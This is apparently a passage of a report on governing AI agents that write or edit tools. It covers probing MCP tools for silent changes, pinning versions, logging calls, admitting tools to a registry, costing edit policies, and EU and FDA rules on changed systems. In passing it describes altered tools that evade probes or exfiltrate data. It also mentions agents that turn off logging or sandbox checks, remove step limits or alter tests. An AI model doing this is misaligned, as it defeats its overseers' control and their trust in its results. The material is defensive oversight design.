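| Tasks that received a wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Tasks successful according to the benchmark | 100% | 100% |

The system prevented most of the wrong values, and it refused no tools in a comparison run where none had been altered. But more than half of the tasks still received at least one wrong value. All the remaining errors came from two tools. One stored data between calls, and the probes requested data that they had never stored. The other accepted so few kinds of input that the system could generate only seven different probes. Both tools gave the expected response to every probe, so running more probes would not have helped.

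In the last row, the benchmark rated every task as successful even when the agent had worked with wrong numbers, so an operator can't rely on an agent's success rate to detect a changed tool.

The test covered only sixteen tasks, and the researchers created the altered tools themselves, so a real attacker might do better or worse at avoiding detection. A tool that returns correct answers while sending a copy of the data elsewhere would pass every probe. The check can also be slow, since 512 calls to a remote tool may take minutes. For tools that always give the same response to the same input, requiring an exact match rejected every replacement that the probes could detect with only 64 probes, while the graded distance needed 512. Probing also runs the tool for real, which for a payment tool would mean sending payments, so it is suitable only for tools that just read data or tools in an isolated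 copy of the system.

The stored responses can also preserve old mistakes, just as tests based on past results can.

In a separate study, Chen and colleagues repeated the same probes on 59 tools from 16 real MCP servers over eleven weeks, keeping every server at a fixed version. Seven tools changed their responses anyway. Three were weather tools whose data had been updated. Another recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and after 55 days its responses no longer matched the stored ones at all. The last three relied on an input-checking library and accepted any release from a wide range, so reinstalling them brought in a new release that worded its error messages differently.

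None of these changes appears to be malicious, and a user would probably welcome newer weather data. But the library case shows that pinning a tool's version fixes its behaviour only if the operator also pins the libraries it uses.

### Editing a copy and recording each call

When an agent repairs a copy of a shared tool instead of the original, version numbers and hashes keep the two apart:

1. The agent copies version 1.0 into its temporary folder and edits the copy.
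2. The harness computes a hash of the edited code and saves it as version 1.1 in a place where the agent can't write.
3. The agent calls version 1.1 by its exact number. The monthly reports continue to call version 1.0.
4. At each call, the harness records the tool, the version, the hash, the input and the result.

A script of forty lines takes up about two kilobytes, so keeping a thousand versions costs almost nothing. The log is what makes the old versions useful later. Suppose version 1.1 handles merged headings correctly, but the edit also introduced a new fault. Accountants often write negative numbers in brackets, and version 1.1 drops the minus sign from these. Somebody later notices this in another table and makes version 1.2. The log might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

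| Call | Version | Hash | What the agent read | Result | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 7c41 | Debt, first quarter | 16,228 | Debt report |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7c41 | Debt, third quarter | 16,174 | Nowhere, because the test failed |
| 3 | 1.1 | a90e | Debt, third quarter | 16,415 | Debt report |
| 4 | 1.1 | a90e | Change in cash, third quarter | 212 | Cash summary |
| 5 | 1.1 | a90e | Change in cash, first quarter | 85 | Sales forecast |
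| 6 | 1.2 | e2b7 | Change in cash, second quarter | −90 | Cash summary |

To find what the fault affected, a reviewer can search for the hash a90e, which returns calls 3, 4 and 5. Running version 1.2 on the same three inputs returns 16,415, −212 and 85, which shows that only call 4 was wrong. The debt report and the sales forecast are therefore unaffected, but any total in the cash summary that includes the figure from call 4 is 424 too high.

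Without the log, the reviewer would have to check everything the agent produced that day. A log with version numbers but no hashes would work only if nobody had edited version 1.1 in place. Otherwise, two different programs would share one number, and the reviewer couldn't tell which calls used the faulty one.

The log needs to include the inputs, or a saved copy of each table, because the finance team may correct a table before the reviewer runs the test again. The last column is harder to fill in. The harness can record which file the agent wrote after a call, but the model may also have used the number in a paragraph or a later calculation, so the reviewer may have to search for 212 by hand.

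For a remote tool, the harness can record the hash of the definition and the version the server reports, but not a hash of the code. If the owner admits that the tool was faulty from Monday to Wednesday, the reviewer can at least find the calls from those days. Calls that bypass the harness don't appear in the log. The finance team's monthly reports run the reader directly, so the team would need to record the reader's version in the reports.

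The harness has to write the log, and the agent must not be able to change it. *MCP-38* also recommends a permanent record of every change to a tool. Programs could add entries to this record but not remove them. Together, the two records show who made version 1.1, when, and what depended on it.

### Discarding a tool or sharing it

When the task ends, the operator should by default discard the tools the agent made. An agent can usually write a short script again for a few cents, while each shared tool needs an owner, tests and updates for as long as people use it. The harness should still keep a copy of the code with the log, where agents can't call it, because a reviewer may need it to explain an old result.

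Sharing a tool makes sense when several people need it and would otherwise end up with slightly different versions. It usually saves little work, but it gives the company one checked table reader instead of five unchecked ones. The Yunjue study also provides some evidence that agents do better with a library of saved tools than with code they throw away after each use.

Before a tool enters the shared registry, the operator should require:

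- **A second user.** Somebody outside the task wants the tool, and the registry has nothing that already does the job.
- **Everything the tool needs.** The entry contains the code, the definition, the permissions and the exact version of each library.
- **Tests from someone else.** A person or a different model writes them from the original requirement.
- **A statement of what the tool is for.** Agents sometimes use a sound tool unsafely in a new task.
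- **An owner.** A named person answers questions, approves changes and withdraws the tool if necessary.

The agent can prepare all of this except the independent tests and the approval. A separate program should then publish the tool, using authority the agent doesn't have.

Little has been published on admitting agent-written tools to a registry, but *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* includes a useful rule for a related case. Its system lets a model write new security tests and accepts a test only if it is safe to run, fails on the faulty program, passes on the repaired one and causes no trouble with normal inputs. These conditions prevent the system from collecting tests that always pass.

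The same idea works for the table reader. A table with merged headings should fail on version 1.0 and pass on the new version, and ordinary tables should give the same results on both. Version 1.1 would have failed this test if any of the ordinary tables contained a negative number in brackets. Otherwise, it would have entered the registry with the fault, so a reviewer should choose tables from several departments rather than reuse the ones from the agent's task.

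Reading the code is also necessary, because a back door like the one in Thompson's lecture passes any test that doesn't try the secret password. Reading forty lines of Python takes a few minutes. A tool that is too long to read should have fewer permissions, or come from a publisher that the company has another reason to trust.

### What pinning costs

Pinning blocks good updates as well as bad ones. If a tool's owner publishes a fix for a security flaw, a harness pinned to the old version will keep using it until somebody approves the new one. An operator who reviews updates once a week leaves each flaw open for an extra three and a half days on average, and sometimes for a full week. During that time, attackers can study the fix to learn what the flaw was.

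Automatic updates remove the delay but let in a malicious or broken update immediately. A reasonable compromise is to block the flawed version as soon as the flaw is known, then test the repair before allowing it. The agent loses the tool for a few hours, but runs neither the flawed version nor untested code. If the company can't do without the tool for that long, it needs a substitute or a faster review of security repairs.

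Operators need to know which tools are out of date and who uses them. *SMCP* (2026), a design for a more secure version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), keeps a history of each tool's versions and uses logs to find tools that still need a repair. In the official MCP registry, however, publishers currently can't delete or withdraw a server, according to the protocol's FAQ. A flawed version may therefore stay available, so each operator needs a separate list of blocked versions.

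Frequent approvals are the other main drawback. A company that pins 40 tools, each with one update a month, has about two updates to review every working day. According to trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description*, a guide for security teams, ordinary updates cause most of the alerts, and comparing hashes doesn't show whether a change is an update or an attack. The guide suggests sending a change to the normal update queue if the version number also changed, and treating it as a possible attack if the version number stayed the same. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker can also raise the version number, so someone still has to review the queued changes.

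People who approve many requests in a row soon stop reading them, as the experiment with Claude Code's permission prompts showed. The operator can reduce the number of requests by pinning fewer tools, removing unused ones and reviewing updates in weekly batches. The harness can also show the reviewer the changed lines and the test results instead of two hashes, so that a spelling correction takes only a few seconds to review.

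Checking a signature and a hash takes the computer little time by comparison, usually a few milliseconds at most. Bhatt and colleagues list other drawbacks, including the need to store private keys safely, extra work for tool owners and the need for many owners to adopt the system before it is useful. A company can avoid the last problem for its own tools because it controls both the registry and the harness.

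Remote tools are the hardest case because the old version disappears when the owner replaces it. An operator who refuses the change has to give up the tool, whereas they could keep using the old version of a downloaded tool. For work that depends on exact results, such as the debt report, this is a good reason to prefer a tool that the company can download, pin and run on its own computers.

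## Choosing between a ban, free editing and conditional permission

An operator who can protect files, test edits and pin versions still has to decide how much editing to allow. The people who build and secure agents disagree about this, partly because some are thinking of the program that runs the agent and others of a script the agent will soon discard.

### Blocking changes while the agent runs

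The strictest position comes from Pillar Security's *Agentic System Self-Modification*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks. It covers agents that modify their own source code, configuration or working memory, such as one that rewrites its code to turn off logging or sandbox checks. The company recommends write-protecting the agent's code and configuration, blocking self-modification at runtime, and requiring approval for all changes. These measures are compatible if people make the approved changes between runs.

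Pillar Security is a security vendor, so it benefits when customers worry about such risks, but there is a good argument for its position. If an agent can edit its own controls, the operator can't rely on any of them. Compliance with a ban is also easy to verify. If the hash of a protected file has changed, someone has broken the rule, and nobody has to judge whether the edit was an improvement.

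The agent may get stuck with a broken tool, though it can still report the fault or write its own script for the task. Pillar Security's entry doesn't mention such scripts, which a coding agent can hardly work without.

The company links its entry to two risks on a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. When it announced the list, OWASP (2025) warned that agents had used legitimate tools destructively and that attackers could poison the components agents load while running. According to SC Media, the recommended defences include signed lists of components, strict lists of permitted tools, sandboxes, and "kill switches" that quickly withdraw a compromised tool everywhere. None of these defences requires a complete ban, although a strict list of permitted tools would slow down an agent that makes new tools, because somebody has to add each new tool to the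 list.

Pillar Security also cites Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter them. The article supports protecting an agent's files from attackers, but it doesn't prohibit changes the operator has permitted.

### Letting the agent revise its whole harness

Xia and colleagues instead propose letting agents change more of their own setup during a task. Their Live-SWE-agent writes only its own scripts, but future agents could also revise their standing instructions, their workflow and how they interact with their environment. Agents could save what worked for later tasks, and developers could train models to make these changes well.

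One argument for letting agents change their own tools during a task is that nobody can design one harness that suits every problem, and agents can already improve software, including their own. Improving an agent on a benchmark beforehand is expensive (about $22,000 for one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine), and the result may suit only that benchmark and model.

There is little evidence for the wider proposal, which would let agents rewrite their whole harness. On 60 problems from SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent, which made tools during the task but did not otherwise change its harness, solved 39. The best of three systems that had rewritten their own harnesses solved 34. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and any support it gives is for making tools during a task, not for rewriting the rest of the harness.

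A harness also contains limits. An agent that could rewrite Live-SWE-agent's loop might remove its 250-step limit because a hard problem needed 260 steps. A supporter of free editing can answer that the limits could be enforced outside the harness. The operator can set a spending cap with the model provider, and the operating system can enforce file permissions. The agent could then rewrite the rest of the loop, and a bad edit would waste one run at most.

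With that answer, free editing still needs a part that the agent can't edit. Xia and colleagues seem to accept some limits of this kind, since their instructions tell the agent not to change tests or configuration files.

### Allowing new tools but no edits to supplied ones

A middle position lets the agent write whatever tools it likes for its own use but not change other people's. NanoClaw applies this rule to MCP servers that come with a plugin, a package of extra features. An agent may request a new server, but if the request would replace a plugin's server, the host rejects it before an administrator sees it. The host checks again before carrying out an approved request, presumably in case a plugin has taken over the server in the meantime. Anyone who wants to replace a plugin's server has to change the plugin.

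This rule keeps most of the benefit that researchers have measured, since nearly all of their experiments concern new tools. It also prevents most accidental damage to other people's work.

The drawback is that faults in supplied tools remain, no matter how many agents work around them. The agent should therefore be able to send its repair to the tool's owner, which requires some kind of approval.

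### Allowing edits with approval

NanoClaw requires approval for new software packages and MCP servers. If no administrator is available to receive a request, the request fails immediately and the agent learns why. A lack of response never counts as approval. Changes to the program that runs the agent go through a separate "builder" agent, so the agent that wants a change can't make it directly.

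An approval in this system can cover less than it appears to. A request for a package may contain only its name, without a version number, so a rebuild after the administrator approves it could install a release that nobody has looked at. Pinning the version would prevent this.

Requiring approval allows useful repairs to shared tools while giving someone a chance to stop bad changes. Critics can object that people approve almost anything, as Anthropic's testers did with most of the dangerous commands. That objection is strong when a person is asked about every command, but weaker when a reviewer sees a single proposed edit at the end of a task, along with test results and a second model's opinion.

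### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation shows when each policy makes sense. Let B be the benefit of an edit, c the cost of checking it, q the chance that it is harmful, d the share of harmful edits that the check catches, and L the loss if a harmful edit gets through. The average value of an edit is then:

unchecked editing = B − qL

checked editing = B − c − q(1 − d)L

A ban is worth zero, because the agent makes no edit. Suppose that an edit saves $2 of work, a check costs $0.50, 1% of edits are harmful, and the check catches 80% of those. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the loss:

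| Loss from a harmful edit | Unchecked editing | Checked editing | Ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1.80 | $1.46 | $0 | Unchecked editing |
| $500 | −$3.00 | $0.50 | $0 | Checked editing |
| $50,000 | −$498.00 | −$98.50 | $0 | Ban |

Checking is worthwhile when the losses it prevents, qdL, exceed its cost. With these figures, L must be above $62.50. A ban becomes better than checked editing when L is above $750, because the harm that checking misses, q(1 − d)L, then exceeds the remaining benefit of $1.50.

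The operator can often reduce the loss from a mistake instead of tightening the rule. If the agent edits a private copy of a shared script, a mistake might cost $20 instead of $500. Editing the copy freely is then worth $1.80, compared with $0.50 for a checked edit to the original. But the copy helps only the current task, while a repair to the original could save $2 for everyone who uses it.

### Where the calculation fails

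The chance of a harmful edit, q, is the hardest figure to find. An operator who sees no harm in 300 edits can be about 95% confident that q is below 1%, but only if they would have noticed any harm. Published figures measure something slightly different. When SkillSmith's developers allowed unrestricted edits, 8.9% of tasks went worse than before. If q were that high, checking would pay for itself once a harmful edit cost more than about $7, so it would be worthwhile even in the table's $20 case.

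The formula also assumes that the check never rejects a good edit. In the experiment by Yi and colleagues, tests based on faulty past results blocked 31% of correct repairs. A check with that error rate would lose about $0.61 of benefit per edit, which is more than the check costs. In the $500 case, checked editing would then be worth about −$0.11, and a ban would be slightly better.

The most serious problem is that q, the share of edits that are harmful, depends on what the agent gains from the edit, so it is likely to be higher for tests than for ordinary tools. If 30% of edits to tests were harmful, checked editing in the $500 case would be worth −$28.50. The check would probably also catch a smaller share of harmful edits, because an agent that keeps revising an edit until it passes tends to end up with faults the reviewer can't see. Operators shouldn't apply a rate measured on ordinary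 tools to oversight tools.

Finally, L is an average. An average loss of $500 could mean losing $500 every time, or losing $50,000 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. L is the same in both cases, even though a small company might be able to absorb many losses of $500 but not one of $50,000.

### A throwaway script in a sandbox

Suppose an agent writes a script to compare two spreadsheets. The agent works in a sandbox without network access, can't write to shared files, and loses the script when the task ends. If the script is wrong, the agent or its user has to redo work worth perhaps $20.

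Free editing is the right choice here. Live-SWE-agent made about three tools per task, so a $0.50 check on each would add roughly $1.60 to a task that cost $0.68. The money would be better spent on checking the final result, which also catches mistakes unrelated to the tools.

That final check is necessary because a sandbox limits what the script can reach but not what people do with its output. If the comparison goes into an invoice unchecked, a wrong number could cost far more than $20.

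### A deployment script that a team shares

Suppose an agent finds that the team's deployment script, which copies new versions of a program onto the company's servers, fails whenever a folder name contains a space. The script has access to the live servers and the agent doesn't, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit the script directly.

The figures differ from those in the table. A five-minute review by a person costs about $5, which is too much for an edit worth $2. But a repair to a shared script helps the whole team, so it might be worth $50. If a bad edit causes a $5,000 outage and the other figures stay the same, unchecked editing is worth nothing on average, while checked editing is worth $35.

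A sensible procedure is for the agent to repair a copy of the script, run it against a test server and submit the changed lines. A team member then checks which servers the script contacts, what it deletes and which passwords it uses. The tests should include the part that restores the previous version of the program, because it runs only in an emergency and a fault there could otherwise go unnoticed for months.

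Keeping the old script ready reduces the loss further. If the team can reverse a bad edit quickly enough to limit the damage to $500, unchecked editing is worth $45 and checked editing $44, so on these figures the review costs slightly more than it saves. The review may still be worthwhile, because restoring the old script doesn't help if the new one has already deleted customer data or sent a password to the wrong server.

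Some problems can't wait for a reviewer. If the script fails at three in the morning, the team may prefer the agent to act immediately. The team can decide in advance to let the agent restore the last approved version without asking, but not write a new one.

### An agent in a product under EU rules

In a regulated product, the law may require a new assessment before anyone can use a changed version, regardless of how the costs compare. Suppose a hospital uses monitoring software in which an agent reads patients' measurements and warns nurses about dangerous changes. The agent notices that one of its scripts converts a measurement wrongly, and it could fix the script immediately.

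The EU AI Act applies its strictest requirements to high-risk systems. These include many medical devices, along with AI for listed uses in areas such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that only prepares a company's debt report would probably not qualify. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, to check that it meets the Act's requirements.

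Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that a change made after the initial assessment is a "substantial modification" if the assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. Anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that lets an agent rewrite a purchased system could therefore become responsible for the whole system.

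Routine maintenance normally doesn't count, and EU guidance on product rules says that a provider needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification hasn't affected. It is harder to say where maintenance ends. Schnurr suggests that official guidance should list the types of change that may raise a system's risk, including added external tools, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts. An agent with free control of its harness could make all of these changes in one afternoon.

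The Act has an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes to these systems are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them at the start and recorded them in the technical documentation. But Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider can't tell whether "the agent may repair its conversion scripts" would be detailed enough, or even whether repairing a script counts as continued learning.

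Small changes can also add up. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic review of whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, although this would add to providers' costs. Such a review would suit an agent that makes hundreds of small edits.

Another of Schnurr's examples closely resembles the shared table reader. A hospital has one system that estimates the risk of surgery and another that monitors patients afterwards, using that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The risk estimator's provider releases an update that it planned and declared in advance. The alarms may then become less accurate, even though the update followed the rules and nobody changed the monitoring system.

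Some of these questions may soon have answers. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, high-risk systems classified by their use must comply by 2 December 2027, and those covered by product safety law by 2 August 2028. Khan and Saeed write that a 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws offer equivalent protection, so the rules for medical devices may still change.

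### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more developed system for approving changes before they happen. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should contain:

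- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their effects, including benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application each time.

A plan is much narrower than general permission to improve the device. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that the FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes and describing each one specifically. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan doesn't give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

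*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, for example, describes how developers used such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung disease. They retrained the software and tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. The new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease and avoiding false alarms. The developers also compared it with the previous version on subgroups of patients, to confirm that it was no worse for any of them.

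Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify the reasons, but cost may be one. For example, if a plan added $150,000 to the first application and each later application it replaced would have cost $100,000 (both figures are invented), the plan would save money only if the manufacturer made at least two of the planned changes.

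An agent that rewrites its tools during a task fits poorly into this system. The manufacturer has to describe the changes before it knows what the agent will find, and has to test each new version before that version reaches patients. A plan might more easily cover an agent that chooses among conversion scripts the manufacturer has already tested. It might also cover a faster release process, in which the agent proposes a repair and the manufacturer runs the agreed tests before sending it to hospitals.

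In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to treat changes to medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper covers changes to models, prompts and safety filters, including updates by an outside model supplier. The options range from the manufacturer keeping internal records of a change to the FDA authorising it beforehand, and change control plans are one possible mechanism. The FDA also asked whether agents that use external tools and act with less human review need additional oversight.

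The paper raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring reduces L in the cost comparison, because the manufacturer finds a harmful change sooner. It reduces L less when a change can injure a patient on the first day. According to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper proposes testing whether agents recognise tool errors and stop for human approval before irreversible actions.

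None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include drafting guidance on generative AI and finalising guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lifetime.

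Until those rules are clearer, the manufacturer of the monitoring software should not let the agent change its own tools in the version hospitals use. The agent can still report the faulty conversion, stop using the affected measurement and alert a nurse. Another agent at the manufacturer can write the repair, because the company will test the new version and obtain any legally required approval before it reaches patients.
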